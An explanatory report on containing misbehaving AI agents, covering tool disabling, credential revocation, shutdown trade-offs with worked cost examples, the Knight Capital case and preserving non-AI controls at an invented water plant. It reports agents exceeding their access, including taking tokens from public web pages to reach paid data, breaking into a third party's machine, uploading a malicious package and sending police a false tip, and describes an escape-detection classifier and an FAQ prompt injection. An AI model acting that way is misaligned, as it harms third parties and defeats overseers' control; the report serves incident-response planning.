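To disable a tool, operators usually have to remove its description from the text the model receives, so that the model stops planning around it, and make the scaffolding reject any call to it. Removing the description alone is not enough, because an earlier part of the conversation may still show the model how to write the call. Operators also need to look for other routes to the same effect. If the plant's assistant has a general tool for running code, and the code can reach the controller, disabling the dosing tool achieves little.

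When operators revoke a credential, the controller or its login service stops accepting the assistant's key. Because the block is at the receiving end, it works even if an attacker controls the scaffolding, and it also stops a thief who has copied the key. It may not take effect immediately, because many systems exchange a key for a temporary access token and accept the token until it expires, perhaps an hour later. Operators therefore also have to cancel tokens and close open connections.

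Incident responders can revoke only the credentials they know about. Saul's *Incident Response Preparation for AI Systems* warns that AI systems create service accounts, keys and tokens that never appear in the inventories responders use. An agent may also pick up credentials that nobody gave it. In another of Anthropic's evaluations, Claude Mythos 5 took working access tokens from a settings file that a local government's property map sends to browsers. It used them to query the map's server directly and reach data that the public normally pays for. Revoking the model's own keys would not have prevented this.

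### When a person and the assistant share an account

Suppose engineers connected the assistant to the pump through an existing control-room program's account, because that account already had the right permissions. Operators use the program to watch the pump and set its rate. If the assistant sends a wrong dose and someone revokes the account, neither the assistant nor the program can send commands. The pump keeps running at the wrong rate, and the operators have lost the quickest way to correct it. They can still use the manual panel, which needs no login, if they know how and can reach it in time.

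This problem is easy to miss because the shared account works until someone revokes it. The controller's log also shows the same name whether a person or the assistant changed the rate, so responders can't use it to tell who made the change. Saul wants responders to be able to identify which business function has just lost access it depends on. To do that, they need an up-to-date list of every credential an AI system uses, with the function it supports, a human owner, and a revocation procedure that staff have tested. The slides give no figures on how often teams run into this problem, but the advice takes little effort to follow, and the list would be hard to compile during an incident.

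The lasting solution is to give each program its own account. If operators discover during an incident that programs share one, they can first disable the dosing tool or block the assistant's server at the firewall, which keeps the account working. They can then give the control-room program a new account, confirm that it can set the pump, and revoke the old one. This is too slow if a thief has the key and can use it from another machine. In that case, someone should go to the manual panel while a colleague revokes the account.

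### Sessions, networks, features and full shutdown

A session is one run of an agent, including its conversation and pending tool calls. The program running the agent ends a session by stopping the process and rejecting any further calls from it. Typing "stop" into the chat only gives the model another instruction. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an automatic version, in which a classifier looks for attempts to escape a test environment. When the classifier flags one, the software blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The classifier can miss attempts, but the block works without the model's cooperation.

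An agent also needs a way to end its own session. In January 2026 an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke the target of a security exercise by giving it a duplicate network address, which made the task impossible. According to SC Media, the model tried to exit eight times but could not. It kept looking for other ways to complete the exercise and broke into a third party's machine. A working exit might have prevented the break-in, although the open network was the more basic failure.

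Cutting network access stops every tool that works over the network, including tools that operators have forgotten. It can also block traffic that needs to continue. For example, if the cable that links the assistant to the controller also carries the chlorine alarms, unplugging it silences the alarms. It is safer to use a firewall rule that drops only the traffic from the assistant's server to the controller. Operators should also keep a connection for managing the server and collecting its logs.

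Disabling a feature withdraws one function from everyone. At the plant, this might mean turning off AI dosing in every template, session and scheduled job, while the assistant continues to summarise logs. The application itself has to reject dosing requests, because if an update only hides the dosing button, another program can still call the function.

A full shutdown switches off every function, including those that were working well. Its main advantage is that nobody needs to know which part is faulty. Server software often restarts a program that stops unexpectedly, so besides stopping the process, operators have to turn off automatic restarts and scheduled jobs. They then have to watch the controller's log to confirm that no more commands arrive. Somebody should take over the pump before the assistant is switched off.

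### What an interrupted task leaves behind

The steps that an agent has already taken may be safe only if the rest of the task follows. Suppose the river is muddy and the plant's assistant has the job of raising the chlorine until the afternoon. It works in five steps:

1. Lock the pump's settings, so that no other program changes them halfway through.
2. Raise the rate from 2 litres an hour to 3.
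3. Queue a job on the plant's scheduler to restore the rate to 2 litres at 2 pm.
4. Ask a separate ordering agent to buy more chlorine.
5. Release the lock.

If an operator ends the session after step 1, the water is unaffected, but the lock remains because the program that should have released it is no longer running. The control-room program can't change the rate until someone clears the lock, so the operator may have to use the manual panel for a routine adjustment.

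An interruption after step 2 is more dangerous. The pump is running at 3 litres an hour and nothing will bring it back down, so once the river clears, the pump will add 50% more chlorine than the water needs. The assistant is off and no error has appeared, so the operator may well believe the incident is over. The lock also remains in place and will hinder a correction from the control room.

After step 4, the assistant no longer controls most of the remaining activity. The scheduler still holds the 2 pm job. If nobody has cleared the lock by then, the lock may block the job and leave the rate at 3. If the operator has cleared the lock and set the rate to 2.5 by hand because the river is still muddy, the job will replace that setting with 2, and the water may get too little chlorine. The ordering agent runs in its own session with its own credential, so it still buys the chlorine. If someone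 later restarts the assistant without a record of what it did, it may order the chlorine again.

In all three cases the operator should check the actual rate, the locks, the queue, the other agents and any outside orders before treating the assistant as contained. Engineers can make this easier in advance:

- The controller can accept "3 litres until 2 pm, then 2" as a single command, which removes the dangerous gap between steps 2 and 3.
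- Locks can expire after a few minutes unless a running program renews them.
- Each order can carry a unique number, so that the supplier's system ignores a repeat.
- The scheduler can check, before it runs a job, whether a person has changed the setting since the assistant queued it.

Databases handle a similar problem with transactions, which either complete every change or undo them all. This works inside one database, but software can't bring back water that has left the plant. Many online actions can't be fully undone either. In one of the July incidents, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python code. Ending a session doesn't take down a package that is already public, and deleting the package doesn't remove copies that people have downloaded.

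Saul lists "killing an agent corrupts downstream state" among the ways improvised containment can do more damage than an attacker. One alternative is to stop the agent after it finishes its current step or reaches an agreed safe point. This makes sense when the remaining steps are sound and there is another reason to stop, such as a suspected leak of the agent's conversations, but not when the next step is the harmful one. Some systems, such as a car in traffic, may have no safe moment to stop.

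### NIST's Cyber AI Profile

US government guidance on suspending a compromised agent is still only a draft. In *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025) apply NIST's voluntary Cybersecurity Framework to protecting AI systems, using AI for cyber defence, and resisting attacks that use AI. They propose a priority from 1 (highest) to 3 for each outcome in the framework.

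For the outcome "Incidents are contained", the draft's cyber defence section recommends AI-specific steps such as "rapidly disabling the autonomy/privileges of a compromised AI agent" and putting it into a validated, trusted state. This recommendation has priority 3 and applies only to AI that defends networks. An approval gate removes an agent's autonomy but not its access, so removing its privileges takes a separate step, such as revoking a credential.

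Containment has priority 2 for protecting AI systems. Megas and colleagues reason that containment matters more because AI-initiated incidents can move faster than people, but that the methods stay the same. This is largely right for credentials and firewalls, which work the same way on any program. It fits an agent's half-finished tasks less well, and neither entry covers them. The draft is more helpful on what follows a suspension. It advises organisations to define in advance what should trigger the rollback of an AI component, and to tell people how long automated defences are likely to stay off. People need that estimate because suspending a defensive agent leaves the network less protected until someone takes over its work.

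The comment period closed on 30 January 2026, and NIST held three online working sessions on the draft in April and May. In a discussion essay for the second session, NIST (2026) treated AI agents as a separate topic and included oversight and access control among the issues the finished profile should help with. By mid-November the project had a new name, but NIST's *Cyber SI Profile* page still gave its status as "Reviewing Comments" and showed no later draft, so the advice on agents remains a proposal.

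### Anthropic's internet cutoff of October 2026

Anthropic responded to its own incidents by withdrawing live internet access from its evaluations while leaving the rest of its systems running. On 23 July 2026 it began to review transcripts of its cybersecurity evaluations, and it stopped all of those evaluations the same day after finding signs that Claude may have reached the internet. It then cut off live internet access for some high-risk and cybersecurity evaluations, and in October it extended the cutoff to all internal evaluations.

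The cases disclosed on 9 October prompted the extension. Besides those already described, an unreleased research model submitted a real government form after its practice copy failed to load or the model accidentally closed it. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide while working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions barred it from logging in or sharing personal information but did not mention forms. The police department's system flagged the tip as spam. Anthropic discovered the tip only on 28 September, and the police called the two-month delay unacceptable. Anthropic considers the real-world impact of all these cases minimal, and much less serious than that of the earlier cybersecurity incidents.

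Anthropic had no single fault to fix. Many of the cases began with unclear or impossible tasks, and some training environments encourage Claude to get around restrictions. Anthropic is changing those environments, but cutting off internet access was faster and also covered causes that nobody had identified yet. However, public tests of web search normally run on the live internet. Anthropic dropped some of these tests and moved others offline, so it presumably learns less about how its models behave on real websites.

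Evaluations that didn't need the live internet could continue, and Search Engine Journal notes that the company announced no change to web access in its customer products. The cutoff also didn't apply to staff who use Claude in their work. It would therefore not have prevented one disclosed case from such use, in which Mythos 5 used a token from a state agency's public dashboard to query its database without paying.

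Anthropic relies on new measures to detect and block this kind of behaviour in most internal agent use of its frontier models and in most evaluations. The cutoff will last until the company confirms that its security and monitoring reliably catch such behaviour. In tests, the new measures blocked every reported case. But Anthropic already knew about those cases, so a stronger test would use cases the designers had never seen.

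## How much to switch off when the cause is uncertain

At the hypothetical water plant, the chlorine alarm sounds just after the assistant raises the dose. The operator suspects the old manual is the cause but isn't sure, and must choose between blocking the manual and switching off the whole assistant.

The smallest sufficient action stops the harm and interrupts as little useful work as possible. A broad stop interrupts more work to cover causes that nobody has identified. There are good arguments for each, and the choice depends heavily on how soon responders can tell that an action has failed.

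### The case for the smallest sufficient action

The Japan AI Safety Institute's *AI-IRS Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (January 2026) makes this case at length. It is a conceptual framework for assessing an AI system by two properties. Observability is how far people can monitor the basis for the system's decisions, its internal state and its data flows in real time. Controllability is how far they can limit the effects of its autonomous behaviour. Together they give four possible states.

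| State | Observable? | Controllable? | At the invented plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | Yes | Yes | Logs show that the dose came from the old manual, and staff block it |
| Limited control | Yes | No | Logs show the same thing, but only the supplier can block a document |
| Limited observation | No | Yes | Nobody logged the retrieved pages, so staff switch everything off |
| Unmanaged | No | No | Staff have neither the logs nor a way to stop the assistant |

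Ordinary containment isolates a unit such as a server, an account or part of a network, which works because those units change little from day to day. An AI system's behaviour comes from a model, data and outside services acting together, and the mix can change from one request to the next. Responders therefore struggle to decide which unit to isolate. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *AI-IRS Approach Book for AI Incident Response (Summary Edition)* (2026) warns that they may overestimate or underestimate how far the trouble extends, and it lists "overly broad shutdowns" as the typical result of limited observation. In its example, a document store turns out to contain personal information, and if the operator can't find and isolate the file, it may have to shut down the whole system.

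The institute recommends designing the system to record which sources contributed to each answer and to let operators stop or replace one module at a time. Operators would do this through a separate control interface with higher privileges, which would keep working while the AI misbehaved. Nimura (2026), in *AI-IRS*, adds that people should take over the work of the stopped components. People also hesitate less before taking an action that disrupts little. An operator who can only stop everything or do nothing may well wait for more evidence.

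The institute illustrates the benefits with three scenarios. In one, an attacker hides an instruction in a company's FAQ, and the call-centre assistant starts telling customers that all returns are free. In the bad version, returns overwhelm the warehouse, nobody finds the cause, and the company suspends its use of AI. In the good version, monitoring immediately detects the altered FAQ and the software switches to a backup copy. The other two scenarios, about an unauthorised shipment and mislabelled training data, follow the same pattern.

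These scenarios illustrate the argument but are not evidence for it, since the institute calls them hypothetical and the good versions assume that the monitoring finds the right cause. They also support the argument less well than they seem to, because much of the damage in the bad versions comes from noticing the problem too late rather than from switching off too much. The warehouse staff, for example, discover the unauthorised shipment only once it is complete.

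In the longer term, the institute wants an AI to make the containment decision. This "Incident Judge" would infer the cause from a record of the system's components and their history, then select the minimum action needed. It could choose the wrong action if it misdiagnosed the cause.

### The case for a broad stop

The difficulty of diagnosis is one reason to stop more than the suspected part. Brennen estimates that diagnosis can take weeks, and Microsoft points out that it may never find a single defect.

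Researchers have tried to automate part of this work, called failure attribution, which means finding the agent and the step responsible when a group of AI agents fails at a task. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) defines the failure step as the earliest step after which every feasible continuation ends in failure. This step is hard to identify because the investigator has to judge what would have happened if later steps had gone differently. At the plant, fetching the old manual is not the failure step if an operator could still have rejected the dose.

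*DCFA* (2026) describes existing attribution methods as often shallow, with worse results on long records. In *StepFinder*, Zhu (2026) reports that redundant and noisy logs make it hard for language models to find the root cause. Zhu's alternative took 79% less time than the fastest method based on a language model. Both papers promote a new method, so they may stress the faults of older ones, and both study failed tasks rather than live emergencies. Still, they give little support to a plan that relies on finding the faulty part within minutes.

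Meanwhile, the harm accumulates quickly. Microsoft warns that a gap in a safety classifier can let through thousands of harmful outputs before a human reviewer sees the first. It advises escalating early, because an unnecessary escalation has minor consequences and a late one could have severe ones. But that advice is about raising an alarm. Switching off a service that people depend on can do considerable harm even when it is the right decision.

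A narrow action can also fail to fix the whole problem. Claude Code had three overlapping faults in the spring of 2026, so reversing any one of them would have left the others. Delay adds a further danger when there is an attacker. NIST warned in 2012 that if responders leave an attacker in place to observe them, the attacker could gain more access or break into other systems.

Even a broad stop may cover less than its name suggests. *Airlock* (2026), a work on containment in multi-agent systems, compares what happens when an operator cancels a run in common agent software. In LangGraph, cancelling stops the program doing the work, but a tool call may already have started. OpenAI's Agents SDK does not stop synchronous tools, which make the program wait until they finish. In Microsoft's Semantic Kernel, agents that have already received a message carry on. Cancelling a run may therefore stop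 less than revoking a single credential.

### NIST's criteria for choosing a containment strategy

NIST's 2012 guide lists six criteria for choosing a containment strategy. Revision 3 has superseded the guide, but the criteria are still useful questions to ask.

| Criterion in revision 2 | A question it raises at the plant |
|---|---|
| Potential damage to and theft of resources | How much overdosed water could leave the plant if the action fails? |
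| Need for evidence preservation | Would a shutdown erase the conversation that contains the old page? |
| Service availability | Who needs the assistant tonight, and for what? |
| Time and resources needed to implement the strategy | Can the person on shift do it alone, now? |
| Effectiveness of the strategy | Does it cover every likely cause or only the suspected one? |
| Duration of the solution | Can staff dose by hand until morning, or for a week? |

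The criteria conflict, and NIST did not weight them. The need to keep services available is a reason to switch off less, while the potential damage is usually a reason to switch off more. NIST also advised a separate strategy for each major type of incident, but responders may not know the type, as with the plant's overdose.

Nelson and colleagues dropped most of this detail in revision 3, on the grounds that response techniques change too often and vary too much for a single static publication. They kept the advice on duration and on setting criteria in advance. They also ask responders to balance quick recovery against the wish to investigate or watch an attacker, and acknowledge that every strategy involves a trade-off. The Coalition for Secure AI's current framework has the same tension. In it, the Coalition tells responders to aim containment at the specific attack vector and to consider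 the effect on the business. Aiming at a specific vector gives little protection if responders have misidentified it.

### The expected cost of each choice

Some invented numbers illustrate the trade-off between effectiveness and availability. Suppose an online shop's AI agent is approving refunds it should refuse, losing the shop $40,000 an hour. The team suspects one policy document. Blocking it would end the losses with probability *p* and cost $1,000 an hour in extra staff work. Switching the agent off would certainly end the losses but cost $12,000 an hour in staff time and lost sales.

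If the block fails, the losses continue at the full rate, so the block's expected cost per hour is:

(1 − *p*) × $40,000 + $1,000

The full stop costs $12,000 an hour whatever the cause. The block is cheaper only when *p* exceeds 0.725, so the team needs to be nearly three-quarters sure of its diagnosis. At *p* = 0.8, the block's expected cost is $9,000 an hour. At *p* = 0.6 it is $17,000, so the team should switch the agent off even though the diagnosis is probably right.

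The threshold is 1 minus the extra cost of the full stop divided by the harm, or 1 − 11,000/40,000 = 72.5%. If the agent were losing $100,000 an hour, the team would need to be 89% sure. If instead a full stop cost $30,000 an hour, 27.5% would be enough. A hospital and a games company could therefore reasonably respond to the same fault differently.

The team may do better than either of these by disabling the agent's refund tool and having staff handle refunds by hand while the agent continues to answer questions. Suppose this costs $4,000 an hour and has a 95% chance of ending the losses. The other 5% allows for a second route to a refund that nobody has noticed. The expected cost is 0.05 × $40,000 + $4,000, or $6,000 an hour. Like withdrawing the plant's dosing tool, this blocks the harmful effect rather than the suspected source.

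The calculation assumes that the full stop takes effect at once and leaves people with every control they need. If the stop cuts off a human safety control, it could cost far more than $12,000. The calculation also treats all harm as money lost at a steady rate, which fits incidents involving refunds better than those involving drinking water.

### Escalating after ten minutes

So far the team has had to keep its first choice for the whole hour. In practice it can block the document, watch the refunds for ten minutes and switch the agent off if the losses continue. Over one hour, the costs are:

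- If the block works, it costs $1,000.
- If the block fails, ten minutes of losses cost $6,667, ten minutes of the block cost $167, and fifty minutes of full stop cost $10,000, which makes $16,833.

The expected cost falls from $9,000 to $4,167 at *p* = 0.8, and from $17,000 to $7,333 at *p* = 0.6. Trying the block first now beats an immediate full stop whenever *p* exceeds about 0.31, so the block can be worth trying even when the diagnosis is probably wrong. In an eight-hour incident the threshold drops to about 0.05, because a longer full stop costs more, while a failed ten-minute trial costs the same.

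These results depend on the ten minutes being informative and fairly harmless. The table shows how the threshold for a one-hour incident changes when they aren't.

| Situation | The block is the better first step when *p* exceeds |
|---|---|
| The team can't change its first choice | 0.725 |
| The team checks after ten minutes and escalates if the block has failed | 0.31 |
| The same, but the check overlooks half of all failed blocks | 0.61 |
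| The check is reliable, but a failed block brings a 5% chance of an additional $1 million loss before the team escalates | 0.83 |

A shop that handles hundreds of refunds an hour will soon know whether the block has worked. The plant's assistant receives about 30 dose requests a day, or one every 48 minutes on average. Ten minutes without a problem may only mean that nobody has requested a dose, so the operator would have to submit test requests with the pump disconnected to check the block.

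The team can also switch the agent off first and restore the healthy parts once it understands the fault. If the team finds the cause within ten minutes, the hour costs $2,833, made up of $2,000 for the full stop and $833 for fifty minutes of the right narrow block. If it doesn't, the agent stays off and the hour costs $12,000. When *p* is 0.6, stopping first is cheaper than blocking first if the team has at least a 51% chance of finding the cause in time. When *p* is 0.8, that chance must be at least about 85%.

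Stopping first suits incidents where one more action could do lasting damage. The drawback is that the team can no longer use live results to check whether a fix works, so it has to rely on logs or a test copy.

Responders don't know *p*, but they can estimate it from drills and past incidents if they recorded how often their first diagnosis was right. Without such a record, they can consider the lowest plausible value of *p*. If the narrow action would still make sense at that value, they don't need an exact figure.

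### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The sums above also assume that a failed action does not make the harm worse. That assumption proved wrong at Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, on 1 August 2012, in an incident involving ordinary trading automation rather than AI. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) sets out the sequence of events.

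Knight's order router, SMARS, split each customer order into smaller ones and sent them to trading venues. It still contained code for Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg was designed to stop when a counter showed that the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the router's code and did not retest Power Peg, which would no longer stop when an order was complete.

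In 2012 the New York Stock Exchange was about to start a programme for retail orders, and Knight wrote code to take part. The new code reused a flag, a marker on each order, that had once activated Power Peg. From 27 July Knight installed the code in stages on the router's eight servers. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked the work.

From about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. After the market opened at 9:30, seven servers handled the new orders correctly, but on the eighth the flag activated Power Peg, which kept sending orders long after it had bought or sold enough.

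Senior staff saw a large position building up in one account, but they couldn't quickly tell where it was coming from because the account held positions from several sources. The account had a $2 million limit, but no automatic control enforced it.

The technology team searched for the fault while the router kept sending orders. In one attempt to fix it, the team removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. This suggests they blamed the new code, a natural suspicion on its first day in use. But incoming orders still carried the flag, which now activated Power Peg on those servers too.

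In about 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, covering over 397 million shares in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks, and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own in 74 others. It lost more than $460 million on these positions. The SEC found that the rollback had worsened the problem, but did not estimate how much of the loss it caused. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, the agency's first under its rule on the risks of market access, without admitting or denying the findings (SEC, 2013).

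OpenAI also rolled back GPT-4o without knowing the cause of the problem, and the rollback worked. This seems to be because OpenAI returned to a complete model that had been serving users only days earlier. Knight, by contrast, restored old code on its servers but left the new use of the flag in place, a combination it had never intended to run. Responders who undo one of several linked changes can create a system that nobody has tested, so they do better to reverse all the linked changes or stop the system.

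Knight could have stopped the losses at little cost by taking the eighth server out of service, but it hadn't diagnosed the problem well enough to choose that action. Disconnecting the whole router, SMARS, would have required no diagnosis. SMARS carried about 1% of all US share trading, so disconnecting it would have lost Knight real business, but surely nothing close to $10 million a minute. In the refund example, if a failed action would double the losses, the team has to be 86% sure of its diagnosis, up from 72.5%, before it commits to the block for an hour.

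One disaster isn't enough evidence that broad shutdowns are usually better. A company that shuts down too little may appear in a regulator's order, while one that switches off a healthy service for an afternoon has little reason to tell anyone. Public cases therefore probably make narrow actions look more dangerous than they are. Nobody seems to have counted the unnecessary shutdowns that concern the Japan AI Safety Institute.

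### Who decides, and when

The SEC concluded that Knight's technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. For an AI system, such guidance could set a deadline for the first action to work and specify the next step if it doesn't. The shop's guidance might require the engineer on duty to disable the refund tool if wrong refunds continue ten minutes after the block, and to switch the agent off if they continue for another five minutes.

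It matters that the engineer can do this alone. In the Coalition for Secure AI's example division of responsibilities, an engineer takes the model offline, the incident commander is accountable for the decision, and the lawyers are consulted. NIST's 2012 guide suggests waiting perhaps 15 minutes for a reply before trying the next manager. At $40,000 an hour, those 15 minutes would cost the shop $10,000, almost as much as an hour of a full stop. A plan can avoid the delay by giving the engineer permission in advance and having the lawyers review the decision afterwards.

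Software can also act on the trigger without waiting for a person. Nelson and colleagues suggest automating some containment actions and letting responders choose others by hand. Knight had automatic loss-limit shutdowns for some of one trading group's strategies, but SMARS had no equivalent. An automatic stop will sometimes interrupt a healthy system. In the refund example, each minute of full stop costs $200 and each minute of the fault costs $667, so the automatic stop pays for itself if at least three alarms in ten are real.

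## What it means to keep critical non-AI controls available, and why

Containment should leave people able to use the critical non-AI controls. At a water plant, the action that stops the AI assistant can also silence the chlorine alarms or lock an operator out of the pump. The refund calculation was based on the assumption that switching the AI off leaves people with every control they need, which is safe to assume for an online shop but not for a water plant.

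No standards body or government appears to have put the rule in exactly these words, although several have come close. To apply the rule, an operator has to decide which controls are critical, what makes a control non-AI, and what people need to have real access to it.

### Which controls are critical

A control is critical if losing it during containment could cause serious harm. At the invented plant, the chlorine alarms, the manual panel and the independent dosing trip all qualify. Nobody operates the trip, but people count on it to stop the pump when they aren't watching. The assistant's summaries of shift logs don't qualify, since staff could do without them for a week.

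Industrial security has a similar category. *Security of Industrial Automation and Control Systems*, an overview of the IEC 62443 standards by the industry alliance ISAGCA, defines essential functions as those that maintain health, safety, the environment and the availability of the equipment. It lists three such functions and names the loss of each.

| Essential function | Name for its loss | At the invented plant |
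|---|---|---|
| Automatic safety function | Loss of protection | The dosing trip |
| Control function | Loss of control | The controller that holds the pump at its set rate |
| Operator's ability to view and manipulate the equipment | Loss of view | The chlorine alarms and the manual panel |

The term "loss of view" is a little misleading. An operator who can watch the chlorine rise but can't slow the pump still has a view, but it doesn't help much. Listing the alarms and the panel separately is safer.

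Essential functions are also a wider category than critical controls, because they include keeping the equipment running. If a bottling line stops for an afternoon, the company loses money but nobody is in danger, so its controls may be essential without being critical in the sense used here.

Whether a control is critical also depends on what else is working. A handheld chlorine tester hardly matters on a normal day, but it may be the only way to check the chlorine level if someone has cut the network that carries the alarms. Operators therefore need to base their list of critical controls on how the plant will run after containment, with the AI off and perhaps part of the network down.

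### What makes a control non-AI

The label "non-AI" is ambiguous. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which nine agencies from seven countries published jointly in December 2025, counts some systems that use no machine learning as AI. Its examples include a class of automatic safety systems and ladder logic, a simple kind of program common in industrial controllers. By that standard, the plant's dosing trip might be AI. The agencies largely avoid the problem by focusing their advice on machine learning, language models and agents.

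For containment, it matters less what technology a control uses than what it depends on. Two questions are enough to sort most cases:

- Does the control still work when every part of the AI system is off?
- Can the AI change what the control does while the AI is still running and misbehaving?

A non-AI control must work when the assistant is off, and the assistant must not be able to change it. Suppose the assistant has permission to edit the chlorine level at which the trip acts. The trip meets the first condition because it works with the assistant off, but it fails the second because a misbehaving assistant could raise the level so far that the trip never acts. Alarms that travel through the assistant's server fail the first condition, even if the server forwards them unaltered and the assistant can't change them, because they stop when somebody switches off the server.

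Operators may also have AI in equipment they think of as conventional. According to CISA and its partners, some modern controllers run small pre-trained models, for example to spot anomalies or keep equipment in a known safe state. Some devices with built-in AI may need an internet connection to function. Such a controller might keep working when the chlorine assistant is suspended, but still fail if both depend on the same supplier's cloud service and that service becomes unavailable. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, a single event that disables two safeguards people had counted as separate.

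### What counts as access

A working control is useless if the person who needs it can't access it. Access has four parts, and containment can remove any of them.

| What people need | At the invented plant | How containment could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | The operator on shift may change the dose without asking | The incident plan reserves every pump change for the security team |
| Working equipment | The manual panel has power and a connection to the pump | Someone cuts the power to a cabinet that feeds both the assistant and the panel |
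| Information | The operator can see the chlorine level and the pump rate | A new firewall rule blocks the alarm traffic |
| Time | The operator can correct the dose before the water leaves the plant | Revoking an account disables the control-room program, so the operator has to walk to the pump house |

People tend to overlook how long a control takes to use, because a slow control still works in a test with no time limit. Suppose overdosed water leaves the plant 40 minutes after the pump speeds up. The alarm sounds within 2 minutes, and the operator takes 3 minutes to decide what to do, 10 to walk to the panel and 5 to set the pump. That takes at most 20 minutes in total, which leaves at least 20 to spare.

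If containment has silenced the alarm, staff may learn of the overdose only from an hourly hand sample. The wait for that sample averages 30 minutes and can last 60, so with the other 18 minutes the total averages 48 minutes and can reach 78. The panel still works, but on average the operator now reaches it too late.

Lost skill has much the same effect, because an operator who hasn't used the panel for years will take longer to use it and may set it incorrectly. CISA and its partners warn that heavy reliance on AI can erode the manual skills staff need when the AI fails. They suggest training people to check the AI against other evidence, such as temperature and vibration sensors, voltage readings or their own senses. At the plant, for example, an operator could hear that the pump is running fast.

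### Three hard cases

CISA and its partners consider it ideal to show an AI system's performance on the screens operators already use, so that they don't have to watch a second one. A shared screen still meets the requirement to keep critical non-AI controls available if the alarms reach it directly from the sensors and stay there when the AI's part goes blank. It doesn't if the AI decides which alarms to display, because switching off the AI could then hide all of them or release hundreds at once. Staff can check this by switching off the AI and triggering a test alarm. They should also check what replaces the AI's figures, because an operator may follow the last suggested dose if it stays on the screen with nothing to mark it as old.

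A manual control that runs through AI-managed software may not give the operator real control. Suppose the control-room program has a slider for the pump rate, and the assistant sets the slider's upper and lower limits to suit the weather. An operator who wants 2 litres an hour can't select it if the assistant has set the lower limit at 3. A designer might make the limits return to fixed values whenever the assistant is off. That would make the slider usable after containment, but not in the minutes before it, when the assistant is misbehaving and nobody has stopped it. The plant can keep the slider as a convenience but shouldn't count it as a critical non-AI control. The panel does count, because it is wired to the pump.

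A **telephone line staffed by people** could let residents tell the plant that their water smells of chlorine. AI software may route the calls or rank them by urgency, so the line counts as a non-AI control only if calls get through without that software. Even then, it mainly helps the plant notice the problem, unless the person who answers can adjust the pump or quickly reach someone who can.

The number of calls matters too. Two people taking five-minute calls can handle 24 an hour. If 200 residents call in an hour, most won't get through, but the first few calls are enough to warn the plant. On a poisons helpline, every caller needs an answer, so two people can't adequately replace an AI that normally handles most of the calls.

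### The nearest published rules

The closest match is IEC's *Industrial communication networks* (2013), part 3-3 of the IEC 62443 series. Its introduction warns against security measures that could make a plant lose an essential service or function, and it counts emergency procedures among these. Ordinary office security measures, as organisations often deploy them, can cause such a loss, according to the standard. A security action may cause the temporary loss of a non-essential function, so the risk assessment should identify which functions are truly essential. In some facilities, for example, engineering support may not be essential.

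One of the standard's general constraints, headed "Support of essential functions", turns this into a requirement. As ISAGCA summarises it, security measures must not adversely affect the essential functions of a high-availability system unless a risk assessment supports doing so. Several design constraints follow:

- Access control must not prevent essential functions from operating.
- Essential functions must continue if a firewall closes completely and leaves part of the plant cut off as an island.
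- A flood of traffic on the network must not stop automatic safety functions from acting.

These constraints come from security practice and predate today's AI assistants, but they fit containment well because revoking a credential is a form of access control, and cutting the assistant's network connection is much like closing a firewall. The catalogue entry for the IEC standard still lists the 2013 edition, which includes a correction from April 2014. According to ISAGCA, many parts of the series were under revision in June 2025.

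*Security for industrial automation and control systems* (2026), from the European standards body CENELEC, is a draft amendment to part 4-2, which covers individual components. The draft requires suppliers of components intended for larger systems to respect those systems' constraints on essential functions. It also says it is essential that login requirements not prevent local emergency actions. CENELEC wants the finished amendment to serve as a reference under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, but the draft was still out for consultation in February 2026.

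The joint guidance from CISA and its partners addresses AI most directly of these texts. It recommends failsafe mechanisms that return any AI-enabled process to conventional automation or manual operation. The agencies advise operators to set thresholds for making that switch, such as a drop in the quality of the AI's output, and to update their existing safety and incident procedures with instructions for bypassing or replacing the AI. They also advise operators to negotiate with suppliers over when AI features can be switched off, and to keep control of that decision.

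The agencies' guidance recommends that AI systems fail "gracefully without disrupting critical operations", which clearly supports the rule, but it doesn't discuss containment actions that damage the fallback. A plant could have an excellent procedure for returning to manual dosing and still write a containment plan that blocks the alarms.

Of these texts, only Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is law. It requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can bring them to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or a similar procedure. High-risk uses include safety components in water supply. The Act, adopted in 2024, set 2 August 2026 as the date the requirement takes effect for such uses. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing that date to December 2027 at the latest, so operators need to check which date is in force.

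Article 14 concerns the state of the AI system, which can differ from the state of the process. An assistant that has stopped with no half-finished commands may have left the pump running at twice the correct rate, so a provider could perhaps comply with the article's wording and still leave the plant in danger.

The other texts are not binding on their own. IEC describes its publications as recommendations for international use, although a contract or a national regulator can make one compulsory. The "must" in the constraints above applies to organisations that want to conform to the standard. The joint guidance is explicitly voluntary, and the CENELEC text is only a draft. An operator who wants a binding duty to protect human controls during an AI incident will mostly have to write it into contracts and internal policy.

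### The argument for the rule

The case for the rule has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An AI incident and a physical emergency can happen at the same time.
2. Once the AI is off, the human controls are all or part of the protection that remains.
3. Containment can take those controls away.
4. Therefore, anyone who chooses a containment action has to count that loss.

Plant emergencies and AI incidents are often connected, so they can coincide more often than chance alone would suggest. If a plant has one emergency a year at a random moment, the chance that it falls within a particular ten-hour AI incident is about 0.1%. But the AI may have caused the emergency, as in the chlorine overdose. A storm may muddy the river and also give the assistant readings unlike any in its training data. An attacker can choose to corrupt the assistant when the plant is already in trouble. Containment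 can also disturb the process, for example by leaving a pump at a temporary setting. CISA and its partners also warn that AI can link actions more tightly and so raise the risk of a cascading failure.

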